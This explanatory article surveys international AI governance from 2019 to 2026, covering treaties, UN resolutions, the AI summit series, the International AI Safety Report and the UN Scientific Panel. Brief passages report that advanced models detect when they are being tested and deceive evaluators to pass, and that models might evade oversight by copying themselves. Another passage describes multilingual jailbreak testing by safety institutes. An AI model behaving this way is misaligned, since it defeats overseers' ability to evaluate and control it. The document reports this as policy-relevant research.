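# International cooperation on AI governance and the future of rights-based AI regulation

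## What international AI governance consists of, and what makes regulation rights-based

International AI governance is the collection of agreements, institutions and laws through which governments try to influence how people outside their borders build and use artificial intelligence. No single treaty or organisation covers the field. The existing measures have accumulated since 2019 and consist of principles from a group of mostly rich democracies, resolutions of the United Nations (UN), a series of summits, a human rights treaty, a new organisation based in Shanghai, and the laws of the European Union (EU), which also apply to companies outside Europe. Most of this is multilateral cooperation, meaning joint rules, institutions or commitments among many states, but some of the most important dealings are between only the United States and China.

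Wide membership, binding duties and protection for human rights all appear in this collection, but rarely together. This is partly because of the legal tools available and partly because governments disagree about what the rules are for.

### The instruments

A treaty is a written agreement under international law by which states intend to create legal rights and duties among themselves. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, an instrument's title normally has no overriding legal effect, so a "convention", a "charter" and an "agreement" may all be treaties. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general objectives, to which states can later add specific obligations through protocols. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, to which states added obligations through the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

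Governments often call a document a "declaration" because they want to announce an aspiration without taking on a duty, but some declarations are binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force in 1948 but has since gained some as customary law (rules that bind states because states have long treated them as binding).

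A code of conduct is more practical and lists things that companies or governments should do. The G7 group of large industrial democracies issued one in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. Codes, declarations and statements of principle are all soft law, which means that states endorse them without taking on legal obligations. A code can still have practical force if a binding law backs it. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku) describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks) as a structured way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

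An international organisation is a standing body with members, a budget and a procedure for making decisions. States usually create one by treaty, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) applies to these founding treaties as it does to others. Joining is a legal act, but the founding treaty may require little of members beyond attendance and money. The newest such organisation in AI governance is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

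International AI governance also includes domestic law with effects abroad, which needs no international agreement. A foreign company that sells an AI system in the EU has to meet EU rules, and may find it cheaper to apply them everywhere. Other legislatures may also copy the rules. Scholars call both effects the Brussels effect.

### What a signature does

For most large treaties, signature comes near the beginning of the process, though news reports tend to treat a signed treaty as finished. Where a treaty requires ratification, as the UN Treaty Collection explains, a signing state has not yet consented to the treaty's obligations. It has shown that it is willing to continue and has taken on one modest duty, to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

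Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any legislation it needs. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes particular provisions as they apply to that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

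Even ratification may change nothing at first, because a multilateral treaty commonly enters into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified it. Sometimes particular states must be among them, and sometimes there is also a waiting period. The treaty then binds only the states that have consented to it. One example is the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Framework Convention). By 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed signatures from 20 states and the EU, but only one ratification, by the EU, and no date of entry into force.

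### Rights, safety and access

Rights-based regulation gives protections and remedies to the people AI affects. Its drafters ask which rights a system could violate, such as privacy or equal treatment, and what a person can do about it. People usually contrast it with risk-based regulation, whose duties grow with the harm a system could cause. The two can overlap, because a legislature can count a violated right as one of those harms. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, also finds that scholars and officials have no agreed definition of "risk-based" and apply the term to any system that uses risk analysis and categories to inform regulatory decisions.

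Other governments, and many researchers, focus on the most capable AI models. They worry that such a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, or that its developers could lose control of it. Their remedies are mostly technical: testing models before release, monitoring them afterwards and sharing the test results. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models.

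For many developing countries, the pressing problem is a shortage of AI. They have few data centres and specialists, and the available models often work poorly in their languages. Governments that prioritise this problem want computing power, training, money and technology on acceptable terms.

These priorities do divide states in practice, though the evidence is easy to overread. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reviews delegations' statements at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026. It found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries, or in those of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in human rights law. The recurring theme was access to technology. But Japan has signed the Framework Convention, so a government's failure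 to mention human rights in one speech does not reliably indicate its whole position.

### One refused loan

Suppose a person in an EU country applies for a consumer loan. The bank runs the application through an automated scoring system, gets a low score and refuses the loan.

Under a rights-based approach, the applicant can make demands that the bank and the scoring company must answer, starting with notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decision-making and its envisaged consequences. The GDPR also generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception permits such a decision, the person can still insist on human intervention,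 give their view and contest the outcome.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, summarises the leading case on how much explanation an automated decision requires. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the assessor must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Disclosing the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the assessor claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The remedy was real but slow, because the customer already had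 a final ruling that the assessor had broken the law and still needed a second court to enforce it.

Lenders can use several technical methods to explain a refusal, and the explanations differ in what an applicant can do with them. Górski (2026) gives examples in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. One method assigns weights to the inputs and shows, for instance, that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. A counterfactual method finds the change that would have reversed the result, such as being 50 or younger. A third method identifies something the applicant can do, such as cancelling credit cards. Applicants can't change their age, but an explanation that cites it could be valuable evidence in a discrimination claim.

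Górski thinks that even good technical explanations fall short, because they don't show whether the bank was entitled to refuse credit. EU consumer credit law limits a creditworthiness assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Górski therefore concludes that a proper explanation would include a legal justification for the refusal. This is a proposal about how courts should read the law, and it goes further than the Court's 2025 ruling, which concerns what the system did with the customer's data.

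If the same refusal were governed by safety rules for advanced models, the duties would fall on other people. If the bank's system runs on a large general-purpose model, the model's developer would have to test it before release, and a government institute might test it too. This testing could help the applicant indirectly by exposing unreliable or biased behaviour early, but it would not give them reasons or an appeal. If the bank uses a simple statistical formula, as lenders often do because their staff can understand it, the safety rules would not apply, however unfair the refusal.

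An access-based approach puts duties on richer states, development lenders and technology companies. For example, a country's banks might assess loan applicants with a scoring system rented from abroad and built on data about people with quite different financial lives. Under this approach, the country would receive computing power and training so that local engineers could build a more suitable system and local officials could inspect it. An applicant who was refused a loan would gain no claim against the bank. But a right to an explanation is of little use if no regulator has the skill to check it, so access matters more for rights than the language of this approach suggests.

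### Is European law really rights-based?

Most discussion of rights-based regulation treats the EU as the model case. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has done the most to establish this view, by describing the EU as rights-driven, the United States as market-driven and China as state-led. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) reject this description of the EU. They argue that the EU invokes rights in its rules but uses them as instruments for managing risk and keeping a union of many states stable. They add that the label matters because it implies that countries which regulate differently care less about rights. They do not claim that the American model is better, but they want evidence that the EU's model deserves its reputation.

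The claim that the rights in the EU AI Act are decoration has some merit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) interprets the Act as balancing harm to fundamental rights against legitimate purposes, including a company's freedom to do business. Sometimes the result is a ban, as with emotion recognition in the workplace. But courts routinely balance rights against other interests, so balancing alone hardly shows that the rights are decoration. The dispute is largely about motive, which is difficult to settle. It is easier to check whether an affected person can demand something, and from whom.

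By that test, the loan case is a problem for both camps. The Austrian customer had a claim that courts would enforce, which is hard to call mere rhetoric, but the claim came from data protection law rather than the AI Act. Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems (systems in listed sensitive uses, which carry the strictest duties short of a ban). Górski points out that the drafters added this right late, and that it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. This excludes credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation. A country that copied only the AI Act would therefore miss much of Europe's protection for borrowers.

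### The texts that came before

Later negotiators could draw on existing soft law. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI. In November 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which has far more members, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, with methods for assessing a country's readiness and a system's ethical impact.

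The UN General Assembly followed with two resolutions in 2024. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. It emphasises that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and reaffirms that the rights people have offline also apply online. It calls on states not to use, or to stop using, any AI system that is impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law or that puts human rights at undue risk. The resolution creates no new duties, since such resolutions are recommendations, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that its existing human rights obligations don't cover AI.

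That resolution covers all three starting points, with paragraphs on testing before deployment, on help for developing countries, and on notice, explanation, human review and redress for people harmed by automated decisions, such as the refused borrower. But that last paragraph sits under a clause that only encourages states to act "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. The Assembly used much stronger language for human rights in general.

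China introduced the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports that over 140 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution gives priority to access to AI through financing, training, joint laboratories, and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. It again states that human rights must be respected and encourages measures against algorithmic bias, but it has no counterpart to the American resolution's paragraph on explanation and redress. Neither resolution covers military AI.

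The Global Digital Compact came last, adopted by UN members on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. It commits them to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that during negotiations more than ten states broke the silence procedure, under which a draft passes unless a state objects before a deadline. It also cites critics who complain that successive drafts grew vaguer for the sake of consensus and that the Compact's objectives have too little grounding in human rights law.

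Several conflicts complicate international cooperation on AI. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and each country wants to rely more on control than on trust in dealing with the other's technology. The United States also objects to EU digital rules that heavily affect American companies. Russia's war on Ukraine has affected technical diplomacy too. Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future at the last minute, and Ukraine signed the Framework Convention while declaring that the convention will not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains control there. The gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries also continues to widen, as the UN General Assembly noted in July 2024.

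## The AI summits and the joint safety work they began

Governments have held four global summits on AI since 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. No treaty governs the series. The host picks the theme and leads the drafting of a declaration, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. The declarations are not legally binding, but the early summits also started technical work that continues between meetings, mainly a scientific report on the risks of AI and a network of AI safety institutes that test models together.

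### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

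These governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or people's failure to control them. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national safety policies, which could differ between countries. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety. They encouraged but did not require companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

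The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a landmark, and it was unusual for Washington and Beijing to endorse the same warning. Four major developers also agreed at the summit to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, as Computer Weekly noted in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

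Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, but China signed neither. The Australian government reproduces both texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The ministers' statement is more specific about danger than any other text in the series. It identifies two kinds of severe risk: a model might meaningfully help someone outside government acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to set thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

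Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them, although the Chinese government did not sign. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models, and not to develop or release products whose severe risks it could not mitigate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

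### Two refusals in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and widened the agenda. The final statement covers energy use, jobs, market concentration and the shortage of AI in poorer countries. Its signatories also reaffirmed their plans for a scientific panel and a dialogue at the UN. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, but Britain and the United States did not.

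The British government agreed with much of the text, but a spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security, the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington and pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell which part of the statement the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's reputation for leadership on AI safety at risk. The trade body UKAI approved, partly because it expected the decision to preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

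The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials had objected to the wording, including "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that policies for growth should come before safety. The two refusals hardly amount to a common position, since Britain said the text did too little about security, while Vance thought governments were already too preoccupied with risk.

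The Paris statement contains no thresholds for severe risk, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by then. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. Their own promises on risk concerned transparency and the integrity of information. This is probably the summits' clearest case of governments setting themselves a technical task with a deadline and then leaving it out of the next declaration.

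### Agreement in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country, from 16 to 21 February 2026. About 300,000 people attended. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants from the American think tank Brookings, describes the summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

The declaration attracted wider support than any before it. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Indian embassy in Serbia, lists 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that the total had reached 91 by 24 February.

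The short document they endorsed is mostly about access: affordable computing, the spread of useful applications, research infrastructure and training. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in it the governments "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses that others can copy, and a shared store of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI.

The United States signed this text while rejecting the idea behind the summits. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation and directed the White House science office, "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He instead offered these countries American technology, with financing and volunteers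 to help install it.

Brookings infers from the US signature that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but the signature is weak evidence because the declaration requires almost nothing of anyone. China's endorsement is about as hard to interpret. China was almost entirely absent from the summit, which TIME noted fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

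Companies announced two further voluntary commitments in New Delhi (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). According to TIME, these did not explicitly mention the coordination that earlier summits had attempted. Nolan judged the event a success for investment but weaker on binding commitments (*India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

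### A smaller group returns to safety

On 9 November 2026, a much smaller group returned to the subject of the first two summits, outside the summit series. Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China signed. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

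The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to disclosing their models' known risks and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The signatories agree to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings, and to create a public repository for them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The wording on serious incidents is weaker, since the signatories recognise the value of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

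Two weeks later, the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports Finnish minister Lulu Ranne's view that the UN had heeded a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway to control frontier models.

Switzerland now has to decide how much of this to bring into the main series. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in events beforehand. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates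 that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda.

The place of human rights at the Geneva summit is less clear. *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (Switzerland Global Enterprise, 2025) listed human rights and fundamental rights as one focus. The two priorities that the Federal Council announced in August 2026 do not mention them. But in July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti had told a UN meeting that AI must be firmly anchored in human rights, as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit, in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

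### How the wording moved

| Text | Endorsed by | On safety | On human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; later New Zealand | Possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | One of many issues that governments need to address |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Help with weapons and evasion of oversight as severe risks; a plan for thresholds | A call to protect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law |
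| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Praise for earlier work; promises on information integrity and transparency | AI should be "human rights based"; reference to human rights law |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Security and trustworthiness; the word "safety" does not appear | No mention |
| Paris, November 2026 (outside the series) | 9 governments and 9 companies | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and incident reporting | No mention |

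The summit texts were most detailed on safety in Seoul and strongest on human rights in Paris in 2025. The New Delhi text dropped that language and drew the most endorsers. Governments may have removed the difficult parts to win wider support, and the American signature in New Delhi fits that explanation. But each host also had its own priorities, and India wanted a summit about access anyway.

China endorsed the 2025 statement, which called for AI to be based on human rights, so that language alone did not keep China away. The United States did not endorse the statement. The human rights language was perhaps easy to accept because it imposed no duty. None of these texts would give someone refused a loan a right to an explanation.

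The November 2026 declaration suggests that an agreement can also address safety without doing much for human rights. It is the most concrete of the five on what developers should do, but it offers very little to the people affected by AI. The closest it comes to a remedy is a passage in which policymakers recognise that legal frameworks need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

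### The International AI Safety Report

The report grew out of the plan made at Bletchley Park to build a shared body of evidence. An interim edition appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Bengio, who leads the work, has won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

More than 30 countries support it, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN. They nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The UN's climate panel works differently, since governments there approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report can therefore be blunter and faster, at the price that no government has formally accepted its findings. It also recommends no particular policies. (The UN has since created a Scientific Panel of its own.)

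The 2026 edition came out in February, before the New Delhi summit. According to Brookings, the report covers the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, including systems that act as agents, and ways to manage those risks. These include testing for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Brookings found the report concrete about tools for testing and mitigation and about whether institutions are ready to use them, and frank about how immature the benchmarks are.

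The report noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The network of institutes

In a statement of intent annexed to their declaration, the leaders in Seoul said they aimed to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

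The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brookings, the American centre was still helping to convene the network in March 2026, a year after Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Technical staff seem to have been able to continue their work under names that their political leaders could accept.

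The members cooperate by running joint tests. In one exercise, Singapore's institute led colleagues from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom in testing whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worked equally well across ten languages. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

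The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They then gave the prompts to the models. Another language model and human reviewers each assessed every answer.

The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The automated judge's reliability also varied by language. This second result matters more for testing methods, because developers test too many answers for people to review them all. If the judge misclassifies answers in Telugu, for example, a company could unknowingly report that an unsafe model is safe in that language.

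A single institute would probably struggle to do this well, because few have fluent reviewers in all ten languages. Safety testing and rights can also overlap, since a model that reveals someone's private information in one language but not in another treats people unequally. Both models were open-weight, so the institutes needed no company's permission to test them. The exercise is therefore little evidence of whether they could get access to an unreleased commercial model, which developers were slow to provide after Bletchley Park.

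### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 negotiated its 2023 code of conduct in talks called the Hiroshima process. The code asks companies to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, watch for misuse after release, publish each model's capabilities and limits, protect models from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The leaders in Seoul supported putting the code into practice.

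The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, which it introduced around the Paris summit in February 2025. Companies describe how they evaluate risks, secure their models, handle incidents, organise responsibility internally and report to the public, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations had submitted answers by April, a small number for a framework open to any developer.

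Outsiders can use these reports to see whether a company claims to use independent testers, compare its answer with a competitor's, and look for contradictions with the documents it publishes alongside its models. But they cannot confirm that a test took place or that a manager acted on the result, because the company writes its own answers. Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, have evaluated the responses and proposed ways to improve disclosure. Work on a second version, which would adopt some of their recommendations, was under way in early 2026.

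### Promises and working methods

Many critics think the summits mainly produce promises that nobody enforces. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA made this complaint about the November 2026 declaration.

The record of the Seoul commitments mostly supports the critics. Publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check, and many companies have kept it. Only a few companies had anything similar before Seoul, while the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted twelve that published or updated a framework during 2025. But a published framework shows only what a company intends to do.

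It is much harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks, because the Seoul commitments created no body to interpret them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without publishing the details of its safety tests at the same time. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

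Defenders of the summits can answer that enforcement was never the aim, and that the meetings gave officials in a dozen governments a reason to build technical teams and gave those teams colleagues abroad to work with. The evidence for these benefits is fairly good. The network formed within six months of the statement of intent in Seoul, has run tests that its members would have struggled to run alone, and has survived a change of government in Washington. Some of this might have happened anyway, since Britain and the United States had their own reasons to set up institutes.

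The two sides are partly talking about different things. Shared methods make a test more reliable once an institute has a model to examine, but they do not oblige a developer to hand the model over or to delay a release if the results are bad. The November 2026 declaration comes closest to combining shared methods with such obligations. Its signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The commitment adds little in countries whose laws already set such standards, and companies elsewhere have nothing to comply with yet.

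## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

The AI summits depend on whichever government hosts the next one. Since 2025 the UN has run a separate process that every member state can join by right. It has a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI and an annual meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern it. The General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, to fulfil a promise in the Global Digital Compact.

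### What resolution 79/325 created

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and proposes 40 of them, taking account of expertise and of regional and gender balance. The General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

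The Panel analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its annual report must be relevant to policy without recommending specific policies. The Panel can therefore tell governments, for example, that current safety tests are unreliable, but it can't recommend that they keep untested models off the market.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart to the panel. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it meets once a year for up to two days, alongside a UN conference in Geneva or New York. Its topics include gaps in capacity, human rights, accountability and open-source AI. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend.

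Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Neither can make rules, inspect a model or hear a complaint, and no state has to act on anything they produce.

Appointing the Panel's members was more contentious than creating the Panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list of 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegation objected mainly to the Panel itself, arguing that it went beyond the UN's mandate.

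Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, answered this objection at the opening of the first Global Dialogue in July. According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of that day's plenary, she told anyone who doubted the UN's mandate to look in its Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. That is a good argument for holding discussions, which is all the resolution provides for, but it would be weaker if the UN tried to regulate developers.

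### A report in three months

The Panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The 40 experts completed it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the Panel, told delegates that the writing took about six weeks. Seven working groups divided the subject among themselves.

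The other co-chair is Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. The two reports overlap on risk, but the Panel's covers much more, including agriculture, employment, culture and the environment. Unlike the Safety Report, the Panel's report needed the agreement of all 40 members. Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Governments will find it hard to dismiss such a report as alarmist, but a well-founded worry may be left out because a few members reject it.

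Bengio reported that AI progress showed no sign of slowing and that no known technique guarantees AI will follow human instructions or laws. The working group on AI science found that safety checks still rely on developers' goodwill and on what they choose to show outsiders. Public benchmarks are becoming less useful because models memorise the answers during training, and advanced models can detect when they are being tested and use deception to pass.

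The security group cited studies in which attacks on coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) succeeded up to 84% of the time. As an example of a capability that can help attackers or defenders, Ressa said an advanced model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Software companies can use such a model to find and repair flaws, and criminals can use it to find and exploit them.

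The findings on benefits carried more conditions than most official speeches about AI. An AI system helped screen 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes can cause, but it prevented blindness only because a working health service could treat the patients it identified. The economics group found that AI raised productivity in well-defined tasks, but found no assurance that these gains would raise growth across an economy. It did not predict mass unemployment. Some American evidence shows relative falls in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, while a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages so far.

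The Panel found that current AI reflects only a handful of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The Panel also found that at least 1,000 other languages already have the foundations that developers would need to include them.

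The working group on human rights, information and democracy focused on persuasion. People found false claims written by AI as convincing as true ones and could not tell the two apart, and developers can tune small models to be as persuasive as large ones. The group traced most of the harm to design choices, such as what an algorithm amplifies, and concluded that removing individual posts would not be enough. The group did not discuss automated decisions about credit, jobs or welfare in its presentation. The technical groups' remarks on auditing that morning would have been more useful to a regulator dealing with a refused loan.

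Several groups acknowledged the limits of the evidence. The persuasion studies measure short-term effects in a few countries. Economic research mostly covers rich countries, large firms and people who work in English. The group on governance reported that researchers can hardly measure how governance affects a company or a country. This last gap is serious for anyone choosing between regulatory models, because neither the EU nor its critics have good comparative data on whose rules work better.

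### Two days in Geneva

Most of the world's governments sent representatives to the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, though published attendance figures differ. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also gives 163 countries, but "more than 3,000" participants, including over 60 ministers. The higher totals may include people who registered but did not attend, since the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, spoke of more than 4,000 registrations.

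According to Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva*, the organisers grouped the discussions under four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, unequal access to it, its safety, and human rights with accountability and human oversight.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made his own proposals in his opening speech. He asked companies to accept a child safety pledge, which would commit them to independent oversight and to testing any system that children can access. He wanted humans to make every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and policing. He also promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing in poorer countries. These proposals are not binding, and the fund would need donors.

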